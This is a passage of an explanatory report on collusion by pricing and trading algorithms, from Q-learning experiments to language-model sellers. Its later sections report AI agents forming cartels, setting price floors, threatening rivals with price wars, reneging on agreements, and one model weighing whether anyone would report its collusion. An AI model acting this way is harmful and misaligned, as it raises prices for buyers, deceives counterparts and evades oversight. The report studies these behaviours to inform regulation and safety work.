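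**A buyer who can leave or wait.** Being able to leave and being able to wait have different effects. If buyers can get the same product elsewhere for 15, the sellers can't charge more than that. This halves the harm, but *C* and *D* also fall by half, so the threshold doesn't change and the coalition is just as stable.

Waiting does threaten the coalition. Snyder (1996), in *A dynamic theory of countervailing power*, models a buyer who can save up orders and place them all at once. A seller who undercuts its partners then wins several rounds' business in one go, while the punishment it faces afterwards is no worse than before. If an order keeps a fraction θ of its value when the buyer delays it by a round, the threshold for full collusion is

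(*n* − 1) ÷ (*n* − θ)

When θ is zero, delay is useless to the buyer and the formula reduces to 1 − 1/*n*. The table uses a θ of 0.75. Between the old threshold and the new one, the sellers can still raise the price, but not all the way. In equilibrium the buyer never waits, because the sellers keep the price low enough that waiting isn't worthwhile.

Snyder quotes a case in which five makers of the antibiotic tetracycline had settled into identical bids of $19.1884 a bottle to the Veterans Administration, whose largest order was for 30,000 bottles. In October 1956 the American armed services' medical purchasing agency asked for bids on 94,000 bottles. Two of the companies kept to the usual price, but Bristol-Myers bid $18.97 and Lederle bid $11.00. A hundred separate buyers could not have tempted Lederle in this way. In Snyder's model, a merger between two buyers lowers the price for every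 buyer, including those outside the merger.

A buyer that can time its orders to break up the sellers' coalition has a move in their game, so it is no longer strictly an outsider.

**A shared reward.** Suppose an operator runs all the sellers and gives each agent an equal share of the group's total profit. An agent that undercuts the others only takes sales from them and slightly reduces the total. *D* is then a little lower than *C*, so no agent gains by undercutting, even if it gives future rewards no weight, and the high price holds even in a single round.

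Partial sharing has a similar but weaker effect. If half of each agent's reward is its own profit and half is an equal share of everyone's, a cheater in a pair earns 750 instead of 1,000, and the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Companies that own shares in one another are in a similar position, which is why Ivaldi and colleagues list cross-ownership among the things that make collusion more likely.

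Lions and wolves have a reason to free ride because each hunter bears the burden of its own effort. A seller in a coalition loses sales by keeping its price high, but a common pool refunds those lost sales. If the coalition also requires effort that the pool doesn't make up for, such as sending messages that use up an agent's own allowance, the participation condition applies again.

### Sellers who need one another

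Up to this point, adding sellers has always made the coalition less stable. Barry, Hatfield and colleagues (2023), in *Not from Concentrate*, show that this need not be true in industries where rivals also work together. Firms that depend on one another's collaboration can use that dependence to collude, and they still depend on one another when many small firms replace a few large ones.

The stability condition shows how this could work for AI agents that pass tasks to one another. Suppose each of the eight sellers in the 100-buyer market gains an extra 100 a round from exchanging tasks with the others, who would cut off a cheater. A seller that cheats still gains about 875 at once, but it now loses 225 in every later round instead of 125. The threshold for stability therefore drops from 0.875 to about 0.80.

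The others must be willing to punish the cheater, even though they may lose a useful partner, and they must be able to recognise it. Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can copy, modify or reset an AI agent at almost no cost, so a cheater could return under a new identity. This would help it escape a boycott but not a price war, which affects everyone in the market regardless of identity.

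Meeting in several markets also gives agents more to lose by undercutting each other. Take two sellers with a discount factor of 0.6, who are alone in one market and share another with a third seller. Three equal sellers would need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to sustain collusion in the second market alone. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, the pair can still collude there if they leave the third seller 40% of that market to keep it loyal and threaten each other with competition in both markets. This lowers the threshold to exactly 0.6, which the pair just meets. An AI agent that sets the prices of thousands of products may meet the same rivals in many markets, so testing it on one product at a time could miss collusion.

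### How well the threshold predicts

Laboratory experiments with people give the condition mixed support. Suetens and Potters reviewed four sets of experiments in which some players chose prices and others chose quantities. Their index, (*C* − *N*) ÷ (*D* − *C*), contains the same information as the threshold, which equals 1 ÷ (1 + index). For the experiments with four sellers, this gives thresholds of 0.57 for quantities and 0.69 for prices, so the players who chose quantities should have colluded more. But the players who chose prices colluded more in all the comparisons but one.

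A more recent experiment, *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, kept the type of game fixed. Players chose quantities in groups of different sizes, and the researchers adjusted the payoffs so that the incentives to collude stayed the same. The number of sellers then had no direct effect on average output or profit. Smaller groups usually collude more, but this evidence suggests they do so because their payoffs differ or because they have a more obvious outcome to aim for.

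The threshold therefore seems more useful for judging a change to one game than for comparing different games. An operator can use it to assess whether adding a seller or hiding rivals' prices will make a given market safer, but it is much less reliable for ranking a pricing team against a trading team.

### Where sellers differ from hunters

The tests in this section began with animals, and the comparison breaks down in several places.

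Sellers who all charge the same price don't have to divide their gains the way hunters divide a carcass, because each keeps the margin on its own sales and customers decide whom to buy from. Such a market has no counterpart to the rules that let Taï chimpanzees reward those who hunted. Members of a coalition do have to divide the gains when there is a single prize, such as a contract that only one bidder can win. They then have to take turns or pay one another, and either arrangement gives them more to disagree about.

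Unlike prey, buyers also come back, so a coalition of sellers can expect the same income next round. That expectation holds the coalition together, and a coalition that gradually uses up its outsider weakens itself. Ivaldi and colleagues show that when demand shrinks by 20% a round, the threshold for two sellers to keep colluding rises from 0.5 to 0.625. At the extreme, agents that can empty an investor's account only once have no future profits to protect, so nothing holds their coalition together if breaking ranks pays better than sharing the money.

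Reinforcement learning usually rewards an agent for its own score, whatever the others get. An agent trained this way has no reason to give up profit just to stay ahead of a rival, which should make coalitions easier. Natural selection is a poor model of this training because an animal's genes spread if it leaves more descendants than its competitors, so harming a competitor can be as good as helping itself. Running many agents and copying the most profitable one is closer to natural selection, and to what the players who imitated the top earner did. Agents developed that way may compete harder.

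That effect may not last, at least among people. Friedman, Huck and colleagues had players choose quantities over 1,200 periods, far more than in earlier experiments. For the first 50 periods the players competed as fiercely as those in previous studies, and earlier researchers had taken this phase for the final result. Then the players began to cut their output, and pairs eventually reached almost full collusion.

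Copies of one model are not kin either. They may have identical weights, much as relatives share genes, but a copy gains nothing from another's profit unless its reward includes that profit. The nearest equivalent of kinship among AI agents is the part of their reward that comes from a common pool. The evidence so far is consistent with this. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that pairs of the same model did not collude more strongly than mixed pairs, and that mixing models did not reliably break up collusion. Copies might still settle on the same price more easily, since they tend to respond to a situation similarly.

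### Outsiders that are hard to exploit alone

Predators tend to work together more when the prey is hard for one animal to catch, and *Group hunting behaviour of lions* reports this pattern in lions. Whether the same holds for AI agents depends on which payoff the difficulty lowers.

If it lowers only *N*, the prediction still holds. Suppose two sellers would each earn 200 a round in open competition, because some customers are loyal. With *C* at 500 and *D* at 1,000, their threshold is 0.625. If the customers become less loyal and *N* falls to zero, the threshold drops to 0.5, because sellers who earn less in open competition lose more if their coalition collapses.

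The prediction is stronger if the difficulty also lowers *D*. For example, a company might release a payment only when two agents both approve it. Neither agent can steal anything alone, so an agent that defects from the coalition gets nothing, and the coalition can hold even if the agents aren't patient. The rule protects the company against one bad agent, but it puts the two agents in a stag hunt.

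But difficulty can also lower *C*. Buyers who can get the product elsewhere for 10.50 are hard to exploit, whether the sellers act alone or together. If coordinating costs the sellers more than the little they could gain, they have no reason to try. An outsider is safer when it is hard for the whole group to exploit, but may be less safe when it is hard to exploit only for agents acting alone.

A coalition that would be stable once formed may still never form, because the first to act gains little alone. A second wolf adds almost nothing to a bison hunt, and an agent that approves a false payment alone gains nothing from it. If each agent independently tries the harmful action at random in 1% of rounds, two agents will try it together in only one round in 10,000, and four in one round in 100 million. Agents that learn purely by trial and error may therefore never discover a coalition that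 would suit them all, while agents that can propose a plan in words don't have to wait until they all try the action at once by chance.

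## Pricing and trading algorithms that learn by trial and error

Two pricing programs can find a way to coordinate more easily than two agents that must both approve a false payment. If each program picks at random from 15 prices, they try any given pair of prices about once in 225 rounds, so they have many chances to find high prices that suit both. Most of what researchers know about whether the programs then keep those prices comes from studies of Q-learning, a simple reinforcement learning method from 1989.

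### How a Q-learning seller sets its price

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation, called a state, and a column for each action. Each cell holds a Q-value, which is the program's estimate of what it will earn from then on, with later profits discounted, if it takes that action in that state and the best-looking actions afterwards.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two such programs in a repeated price game. The sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make, and a seller that charges more than its rival loses some of its customers but not all. The state is the pair of prices from the last round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 states, so each table has 3,375 cells. In every round, each program goes through four steps:

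1. It finds the row for the last pair of prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, but sometimes it picks a price at random to learn about prices that look worse.
3. It collects the round's profit and observes the rival's price, which gives it the new state.
4. It updates the one cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × highest estimate in the new row)

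The learning rate, α, determines how much the latest round counts, and δ is the discount factor. In the main experiment α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95.

Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.78, which earns each of them 0.323 a round under the researchers' demand formula. One seller tries 1.62 and earns 0.355. Say its estimate for that cell was 6.50, and the highest estimate in the new row is 6.00 because the rounds after a price cut have usually been poor. The new estimate is

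0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.00) ≈ 6.43

Charging 1.78 forever is worth 0.323 ÷ 0.05, or 6.46, so the price cut now looks slightly worse than keeping the price at 1.78. The program has recorded only that this cell leads to less profitable rounds, not that its rival retaliates.

Both programs started by choosing entirely at random and experimented less as time passed. In the main experiment, they made 67% of their choices at random after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million. They could not send messages and started with no knowledge of the market.

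### The profit-gain index

The researchers let each pair play until neither program had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 rounds. They then calculated the profit-gain index:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) ÷ (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ is the profit at the competitive price, and πᴹ is the profit when both charge what a single monopolist would. The competitive price in this market is about 1.47, which earns each seller 0.223 a round, and the monopoly price is about 1.92, which earns each 0.337. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

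Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and speed of exploration, and the average index was between 0.70 and 0.90 for all of them. It was 0.85 in the main experiment, which they ran 1,000 times.

Buyers lose more than the sellers gain. If both sellers charge 1.78, the index is 0.87, and the demand formula implies that 83% of potential buyers still buy, down from 94% at the competitive price. The two sellers together gain 0.20 a round, while buyers lose about 0.27 through the higher price and the purchases they give up.

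The payoffs predict part of this result. By the stability condition, two sellers can sustain the monopoly price in this market if their discount factor is at least about 0.4. When the researchers lowered the discount factor, the index fell steadily, to only 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.35. Below that, the index rose a little, which the condition does not predict. Calvano and colleagues think it rose because a lower discount factor also changes how fast the programs learn. Programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish a price cut, priced close to the competitive level.

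More sellers also meant less collusion. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Some of that decline occurred because a third seller enlarges each table to about 50,000 cells, which makes learning harder. When the researchers gave three sellers more time to explore, the index rose to nearly 0.75. Collusion persisted when costs were unequal, and the index was still 0.76 when one seller's cost was half the other's. A competitor that entered and left the market at random disrupted collusion most, reducing the index to less than 0.60.

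### Forcing a price cut

Sellers may charge high prices because they expect rivals to retaliate against a cut, or because they have not noticed that a cut would raise their profits. To find out which, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair of pricing programs had settled into stable behavior, then made one of them charge whatever price would earn it the most in a single round. After that, both programs went back to the strategies they had learned.

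The rival cut its own price in the next round. When the pair had settled at 1.78, the rival cut to about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price ended up worse off than if it had not cut. For pairs at 1.78, it typically lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit.

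Two details suggest that this was punishment and not a mechanical drift back to the old price. After a small forced cut, both programs then charged even less than the forced price, which drift would not explain. Punishments were also harsher under the learning settings that produced higher profits.

### What the price war deters

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 pairs and confirmed the basic result, finding that a one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of them. Their further tests on the same programs with learning switched off count against the idea of a deliberate threat.

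When they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival responded with a price cut in 960 pairs, just as it did after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had found the same thing earlier. A rule that punishes any departure from the agreed price would also behave like this, so the result is not decisive. But in 914 pairs, play returned to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from all 225 possible states, so those pairs would have recovered from any disturbance.

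The programs also did badly against a scripted opponent that began by cooperating but would punish the first price cut forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the trained programs had undercut it. The researchers hand-wrote punishing strategies that fit in the table, so it is large enough to hold a better strategy.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's most damaging finding is that the programs could have earned more by cheating in more elaborate ways. They calculated the best possible plan against each program's actual partner, allowing for several price cuts and the partner's reactions. On average, this plan earned 17.5% more than the program did. Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half their pairs were in equilibrium and that the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say the earlier figure reflects one departure at a time, while theirs covers a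 whole sequence. They also trained their programs differently, and when they trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the gain fell to 10.4%.

So the price war deters a seller that cuts its price once and then returns to its earlier pricing, but it would not deter a seller that could plan ahead. The programs never find the better plan because they have stopped experimenting by the time it would be profitable.

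The arrangement is fragile when the programs change partners. Within the original pairs, prices were 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, which is close to the earlier result because profits change little near the monopoly price. When the researchers matched programs from different training runs, that figure fell to 13%. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar drop, from an index of 0.85 to about 0.20, but they had let their programs keep learning. Their new pairs recovered most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original training time.

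These pairs may not be colluding if collusion requires a working system of rewards and punishments, as Harrington argues. They still meet the definition used here, because each program's prices make sense only with the partner it learned alongside, which means the two have coordinated, and buyers pay more as a result. The finding matters most to someone trying to stop them, because replacing one of the sellers should lower prices, though not for long if the programs keep learning.

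### Slow learners and poor learners

At middling settings, the programs in the original study took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would be eight years if sellers changed their prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise much earlier, and that firms can train their programs in simulations before using them. Their own test with new partners limits the second argument, since a program trained in a simulation would at first coordinate poorly with a real competitor.

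Newer algorithms learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) studied soft actor-critic, a method that can choose any price within a range. Programs using it can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or about six months at five minutes a round. In 36% of the simulations, they learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. In the rest, the best cut typically gained a seller only hundredths of a percent, so the seller had very little reason to make one. But Frick tested only one-round cuts, and the audit of Q-learning shows that longer plans can be much more profitable.

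Another objection is that the high prices are mistakes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who let short-sighted programs update their estimates for every price in each round, including prices they had not charged. Those programs learned that undercutting was profitable, and prices fell to the competitive level. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes experiments in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude. It also notes that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

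Calvano and colleagues answer that badly designed programs would not last long in the market, and that their own programs priced low whenever collusion could not be an equilibrium. The first point may be too optimistic, because an owner whose program earns far more than the competitive profit has little reason to suspect that anything is wrong with it. An owner who installed a better program would gain at first, but if both owners did so, both might end up earning less.

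The objection about Q-learning's popularity is harder to answer with simulations. It means that the index of 0.85 applies to one simple algorithm in one kind of market and is a poor basis for predicting how far prices will rise in a real market.

### High prices without a threat

In all these experiments, researchers looked for punishment because economists regarded it as the main explanation for high prices other than error. A later paper, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024), shows that prices can be high even when neither seller's algorithm contains a threat and both sellers are pursuing their own revenue. In the paper, two sellers enter a market one after the other. The first installs a "no-regret" algorithm, which guarantees that in the long run it earns about as much as the best single price would have earned against the same competitor.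 Economists usually consider such an algorithm reasonable and competitive. The second seller then chooses a pricing policy that does well against that algorithm.

That policy can be as simple as drawing prices at random from a fixed list, without looking at what the first seller does. Suppose, for example, that production costs nothing, a buyer will pay up to $1, and the cheaper seller makes the sale. The second seller charges exactly $1 in 37% of rounds and picks a price between 37 cents and $1 in the others. Across all rounds, the chance that its price is at least *p* is 0.37 ÷ *p*, for any *p* in that range.

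If the first seller charges *p*, it makes the sale with probability 0.37 ÷ *p* and so earns 37 cents on average, whichever *p* it chooses. The second seller needs only a tiny adjustment to its list to make prices just under $1 slightly better than the rest, and the first seller's algorithm will learn to charge them. The results are as follows:

| | Share of rounds in which it sells | Average price when it sells | Average revenue per round |
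|---|---|---|---|
| First seller (learns) | 37% | almost $1.00 | 37 cents |
| Second seller (fixed list) | 63% | 58 cents | 37 cents |

The buyer pays 74 cents on average in a market where competition would bring the price close to zero. This matches numerical evidence from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues that the sellers together earn at least about 74% of a monopolist's revenue.

The second seller would sell more often if it shifted its list towards lower prices, but the first seller would then learn to charge less as well. The first seller already charges its best price against that list. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that, for some no-regret algorithms, neither seller can gain by switching to any other algorithm. They also show that any policy that earns the second seller at least as much as random pricing leads to prices well above the competitive level.

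Hartline declined to call this example collusion in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*. A regulator who inspected either program for a threat would not find one. The combination of the two programs matters more. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that when both sellers use mean-based algorithms, a common type of no-regret algorithm, prices in this simple market fall to the competitive level.

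### Petrol stations in Germany

Firms rarely disclose what software sets their prices, so evidence from real markets is scarce. The best-known study, by the economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, looks at German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing became widely available in 2017, according to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023). The economists did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed its prices and how quickly it responded to rivals.

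Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, the economists used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt, since decisions made at brand headquarters depend less on local conditions.

After stations adopted the pricing software, margins rose at those with local competitors but not at those with a local monopoly. In areas with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. These results are consistent with the software weakening competition. If it had only predicted demand better, monopolists should have benefited too, and a station should have gained whether or not its neighbour used the same software.

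The study can't show how the software kept prices up. Stations may have learned to punish price cuts, their programs may have learned poorly, or one station's program may have followed a rigid rule to which the other adapted. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that market data record only what a particular group of algorithms does once its behaviour has settled. An economist can't force a station to cut its price for a day to see how its neighbour reacts. Drivers pay more in all three cases, but the remedy would be different in each.

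### Traders who hold back

The long training times matter less in financial markets, where programs can act far more often. At one decision a second, 850,000 rounds take about ten days. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies Q-learning programs as traders, with other investors as the outsiders.

In each round of their simulated market, people trade a short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. There are four kinds of participant:

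- Informed speculators know what the asset will pay at the end of the round. The Q-learning programs play this part.
- Noise traders buy and sell at random, for instance because they need cash.
- Information-insensitive investors buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above, whatever the latest news.
- A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, but not who placed them. It sets a price that keeps its own holdings small and close to the asset's likely value.

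Speculators with good news want to buy, but each purchase raises the price they all pay, so they would earn more as a group if each bought less. In a simplified version of the model with two speculators and no noise, the asset is usually worth 100, both speculators know that it will pay 112 this time, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. The investors who sell to them get less than the asset is worth.

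| | Units each speculator buys | Price | Profit of each speculator | Loss of the investors who sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trades for itself | 4 and 4 | 108 | 16 and 16 | 32 |
| Both hold back | 3 and 3 | 106 | 18 and 18 | 36 |
| One breaks ranks | 4.5 and 3 | 107.5 | 20.25 and 13.5 | 33.75 |

Profits rank in the same order as in a price cartel. By the stability condition, the two traders can keep holding back if their discount factor is at least 0.53. All their gains come from the investors who sell to them. People who rely on the market price for information also lose, because the price moves only halfway to the asset's true value instead of two-thirds of the way.

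In the simulations, the programs earned more than competitive profits under a wide range of conditions. Dou and colleagues found that when the programs colluded more, prices were less informative, mispricing was greater and the market was less liquid, meaning that each order moved the price more. They identified two ways the programs came to trade less aggressively.

### Price triggers

A speculator can't see the others' orders, but it knows the last price and the asset's last payoff. In the example, it could tell from a price of 107.5 instead of 106 that somebody had bought too much. Speculators can then collude by holding back as long as prices move only moderately on news, and trading aggressively for a while after a price has moved too far.

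Dou and colleagues prove that this works only if prices are informative enough. Noise traders must not move the price much, or their orders will hide a cheater's. There must also be many information-insensitive investors. Without them, the market maker concentrates on working out the asset's value from the orders it receives. Speculators then have to trade cautiously anyway to avoid giving away what they know, so it is hard to tell from the price whether one of them has cheated.

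The Q-learning programs had no concept of cheating or punishment, yet they arrived at something very similar:

1. Early on, a program faces opponents that choose at random, and aggressive trading earns the most.
2. As exploration declines, all the programs trade aggressively. They reduce one another's profits, and their estimates for aggressive trading fall.
3. Occasional experiments reveal that holding back pays better in rounds that follow a moderate price move.
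4. When all the programs hold back in those rounds, the next price move is moderate too, so the pattern sustains itself.
5. After a large price move, aggressive trading still has the highest estimate. All of them switch to it for a time, which has the same effect as a punishment.

### Artificial stupidity

When noise traders move prices a great deal, price triggers stop working, but the programs often still collude because they all make the same mistake in learning.

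Suppose noise traders happen to buy at the same moment as a program and push the price up by 10. This lowers the program's profit by 45 if it ordered 4.5 units, but by only 30 if it ordered 3. After such a loss, the program sharply reduces its estimate of what the larger order earns and stops placing it, so it gets no new results that would correct the estimate. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because if noise traders sell and the larger order earns an unusually large profit, the program keeps placing that order until its estimate returns to a realistic level.

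Only bad luck therefore has a permanent effect on what a program learns. This counts most against aggressive orders, because noise affects them most. Eventually every program trades cautiously, and each earns more because the others are cautious too. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and they call the use of price triggers collusion through "artificial intelligence".

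Having fewer speculators strengthens both kinds of collusion, but more noise weakens the kind that relies on price triggers and strengthens the kind that comes from a shared bias. A higher discount factor helps the programs collude through price triggers but makes little difference to the bias. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank conference, includes a chart of the programs' profits that shows collusion at low and high levels of noise, but not in between.

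The stability condition therefore applies to only one of these mechanisms. Even if an operator calculates that a group of traders is too impatient to collude, they could still all hold back out of misplaced caution. Hiding prices or adding noise should break up a coalition that relies on monitoring, but it could make this misplaced caution worse.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the finance writer Brown (2025) objects to the researchers' vocabulary, because collusion means a secret agreement and the researchers themselves deny that there was any agreement, communication or intent. This objection is weak for price triggers, because each program's trading depends on evidence of what the others did, which is all that tacit coordination requires. It is stronger for artificial stupidity. In *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left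 unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025), Dou said that the programs "just believed sub-optimal trading behavior as optimal". Programs that each avoid a strategy because of their own bad luck are not responding to one another, so by the definition used here they are not colluding, even though other investors lose in the same way.

### Investors who chase prices

The programs in that study react only to the last round. In a follow-up, the same researchers gave their speculators a planning module so they could consider how a trade today would change the market later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that also contains positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after prices fall. Arbitrageurs, who profit by correcting wrong prices, have too little money to correct them fully.

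Goldstein describes how the programs learned to buy together when good news arrives, pushing the price above what the news justifies. The rise attracts the feedback investors. The programs then wind down their positions, and the price returns to the asset's true value. They profit both as the price rises and as it falls. Bad news allows the same scheme in reverse, with a price that falls too far and then recovers.

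Dou gives two reasons why this is harder to sustain than a high price. Once a large bubble has formed, each speculator has a reason to abandon the original plan, because selling before the others gets it a better price. When no large bubble forms, punishment is weak because the others have little profit to withhold. The programs still coordinated without communicating when feedback trading was strong, by settling on a more complicated set of price triggers.

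Goldstein thinks such experiments are a good guide to real markets because AI agents, unlike human volunteers, don't know whether they are in a laboratory. That removes one source of error, but a simulated market can still differ from a real one in who trades there and how. The pricing programs didn't know they were in a laboratory either, yet they stopped colluding when they met new partners. Goldstein acknowledges that there are no data on which traders use which algorithms, so researchers can't yet check for these patterns in actual trading.

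If the results do carry over, the feedback investors are in a worse position than the buyers in a price cartel. Buyers limit their losses by buying less when the price rises, whereas feedback investors buy more, and without their purchases the speculators would have nobody to sell to at the inflated price. Feedback investors could protect themselves by ignoring price rises that are not based on news, but only the speculators know which rises those are.

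## Language-model agents as sellers

A Q-learning program starts with no knowledge of its market and can take hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a price. A language-model agent has already learned about competition from its training texts, including textbook accounts of cartels and price wars. If its operator lets it send messages, it can also propose a price to its rivals instead of waiting for them to find it by experiment.

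### Prices without messages

*Who Leads and Who Collects* describes an early experiment, from 2024, in which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two agents running OpenAI's GPT-4, now several generations old, into the price game that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning programs. Each agent had an instruction to maximise long-run profit, a record of recent rounds, and its own short notes on its plans and what it had learned. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them to coordinate. They reached prices above the competitive level within a few dozen rounds.

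Prices stayed above the competitive level in all the versions of the instruction the researchers compared, though small differences in wording affected how far above. The researchers also analysed the agents' notes and concluded that concern about price wars helped to keep prices up. The notes are weaker evidence than the prices, because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

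The instruction can also make an agent more or less patient. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two agents with long planning horizons settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level, while two with short horizons priced competitively. An owner who asks for profit "in the long run" may only want sensible management, but in a repeated game that request gives the agent the patience it needs to collude with other sellers.

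Sellers can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. In another 2024 experiment, Lin and colleagues had two agents, each running a firm, decide how much of two goods to produce. Each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival. Without exchanging messages, each agent withdrew from the market for the good its rival made more cheaply.

To see why this pays, suppose the price of each good is 100 minus the number of units on sale, and each firm can make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50.

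| What happens in the round | First firm earns | Second firm earns | Prices of the two goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms sell both goods | 722 | 722 | 63.33 and 63.33 |
| Each firm sells only its cheaper good | 900 | 900 | 70 and 70 |
| The first firm also enters the second firm's market | 1,000 | 600 | 70 and 60 |

The two firms can keep to their own markets if their discount factor is at least 0.36, according to the stability condition. Buyers lose about 444 a round, more than the 356 the firms gain together.

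But withdrawal alone doesn't prove collusion, because a firm with higher costs produces less even under competition. In this example, it would stay out altogether if its cost were 70 or more. An observer has to check whether the absent firm could have made money by entering.

### A private channel and a public board

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares sellers that could talk to each other with sellers that could not. Three to eight agents played a pricing game in which each paid a wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit.

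When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the market with the others. By the third round, they had agreed on price floors.

Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They could still see a public board of listings, and they used it to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but sellers of the same product would also charge identical prices if competition had driven them all down to cost. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far the matched prices were above the cost of 10, which Anthropic doesn't report. It also doesn't name the model or give the number of games. The agreed price floors are better evidence of collusion, because the agents stated in writing what they were doing.

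A court would treat a written price floor as an agreement, whereas matching prices on a public board is parallel conduct, which American plaintiffs struggle to build a case on. Removing the private channel could therefore remove the evidence of an agreement and leave the price high.

A forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, describes similar behaviour among bidders in eight-round auctions. All the models it covers used a messaging channel to agree on price floors and enforce them, although their instructions did not suggest this.

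### Copies that act alike

Anthropic thinks one reason agents collude easily is that copies of a model tend to make the same choices. In one experiment, 30 agents came online together to build a game, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. More than half built one of two kinds of program, even though they could have messaged each other to divide up the work.

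Sellers that act alike can more easily settle on a price without discussion. The clearest evidence comes from *Who Leads and Who Collects*, which tested inexpensive models from four companies. Sellers run by Google's Gemini opened at a price of 3.00 in all 220 cases, and sellers run by Claude opened at 2.50 in all 220. Four copies of either model therefore started a game at the same price.

Identical agents' tendency to act alike can also destroy a coalition. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. A group of identical sellers might start a price war just as suddenly. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

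### A year of vending machines

The San Francisco company Andon Labs has tested sellers over much longer periods. Its *Vending-Bench 2* measures how well a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance at the end. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and transfer money, according to TechFeed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) explains that customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so a small price difference can decide who makes the sale.

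The table covers the Arena through 2026. Opus and Fable are Claude models, Kimi comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Grok comes from xAI.

| Reported in | Models | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro | Opus 4.6 organised a cartel |
| May | Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models |
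| June | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 refused |
| July | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a floor, the others agreed, and Sol undercut them |
| September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

Inc. reports the February cartel, in which Opus 4.6 wrote to one rival about its coordination with another.

In May, Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone would report it for collusion, decided that the rules did not forbid coordinating prices, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened price wars, warning in one email that a rival with smaller reserves "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom" unless the rival restored its prices. Opus 4.8 stated both the agreed price and the punishment for departing from it, whereas the Q-learning programs never had to state a threat, and the audit of their strategies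 cast doubt on whether they had one.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 proposed every cartel in the five games behind the June results. GPT-5.5 never accepted, though it had joined cartels in earlier games against Opus 4.7. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent its rivals about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8. The extra emails explain only part of the difference, because Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than twice as high after Andon Labs adjusted for the total number sent.

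### A floor of $2.15

The July games show how quickly an agreement can fail. The models knew that their rivals were also AI models, but they all had human names, so they couldn't tell which was which. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026).

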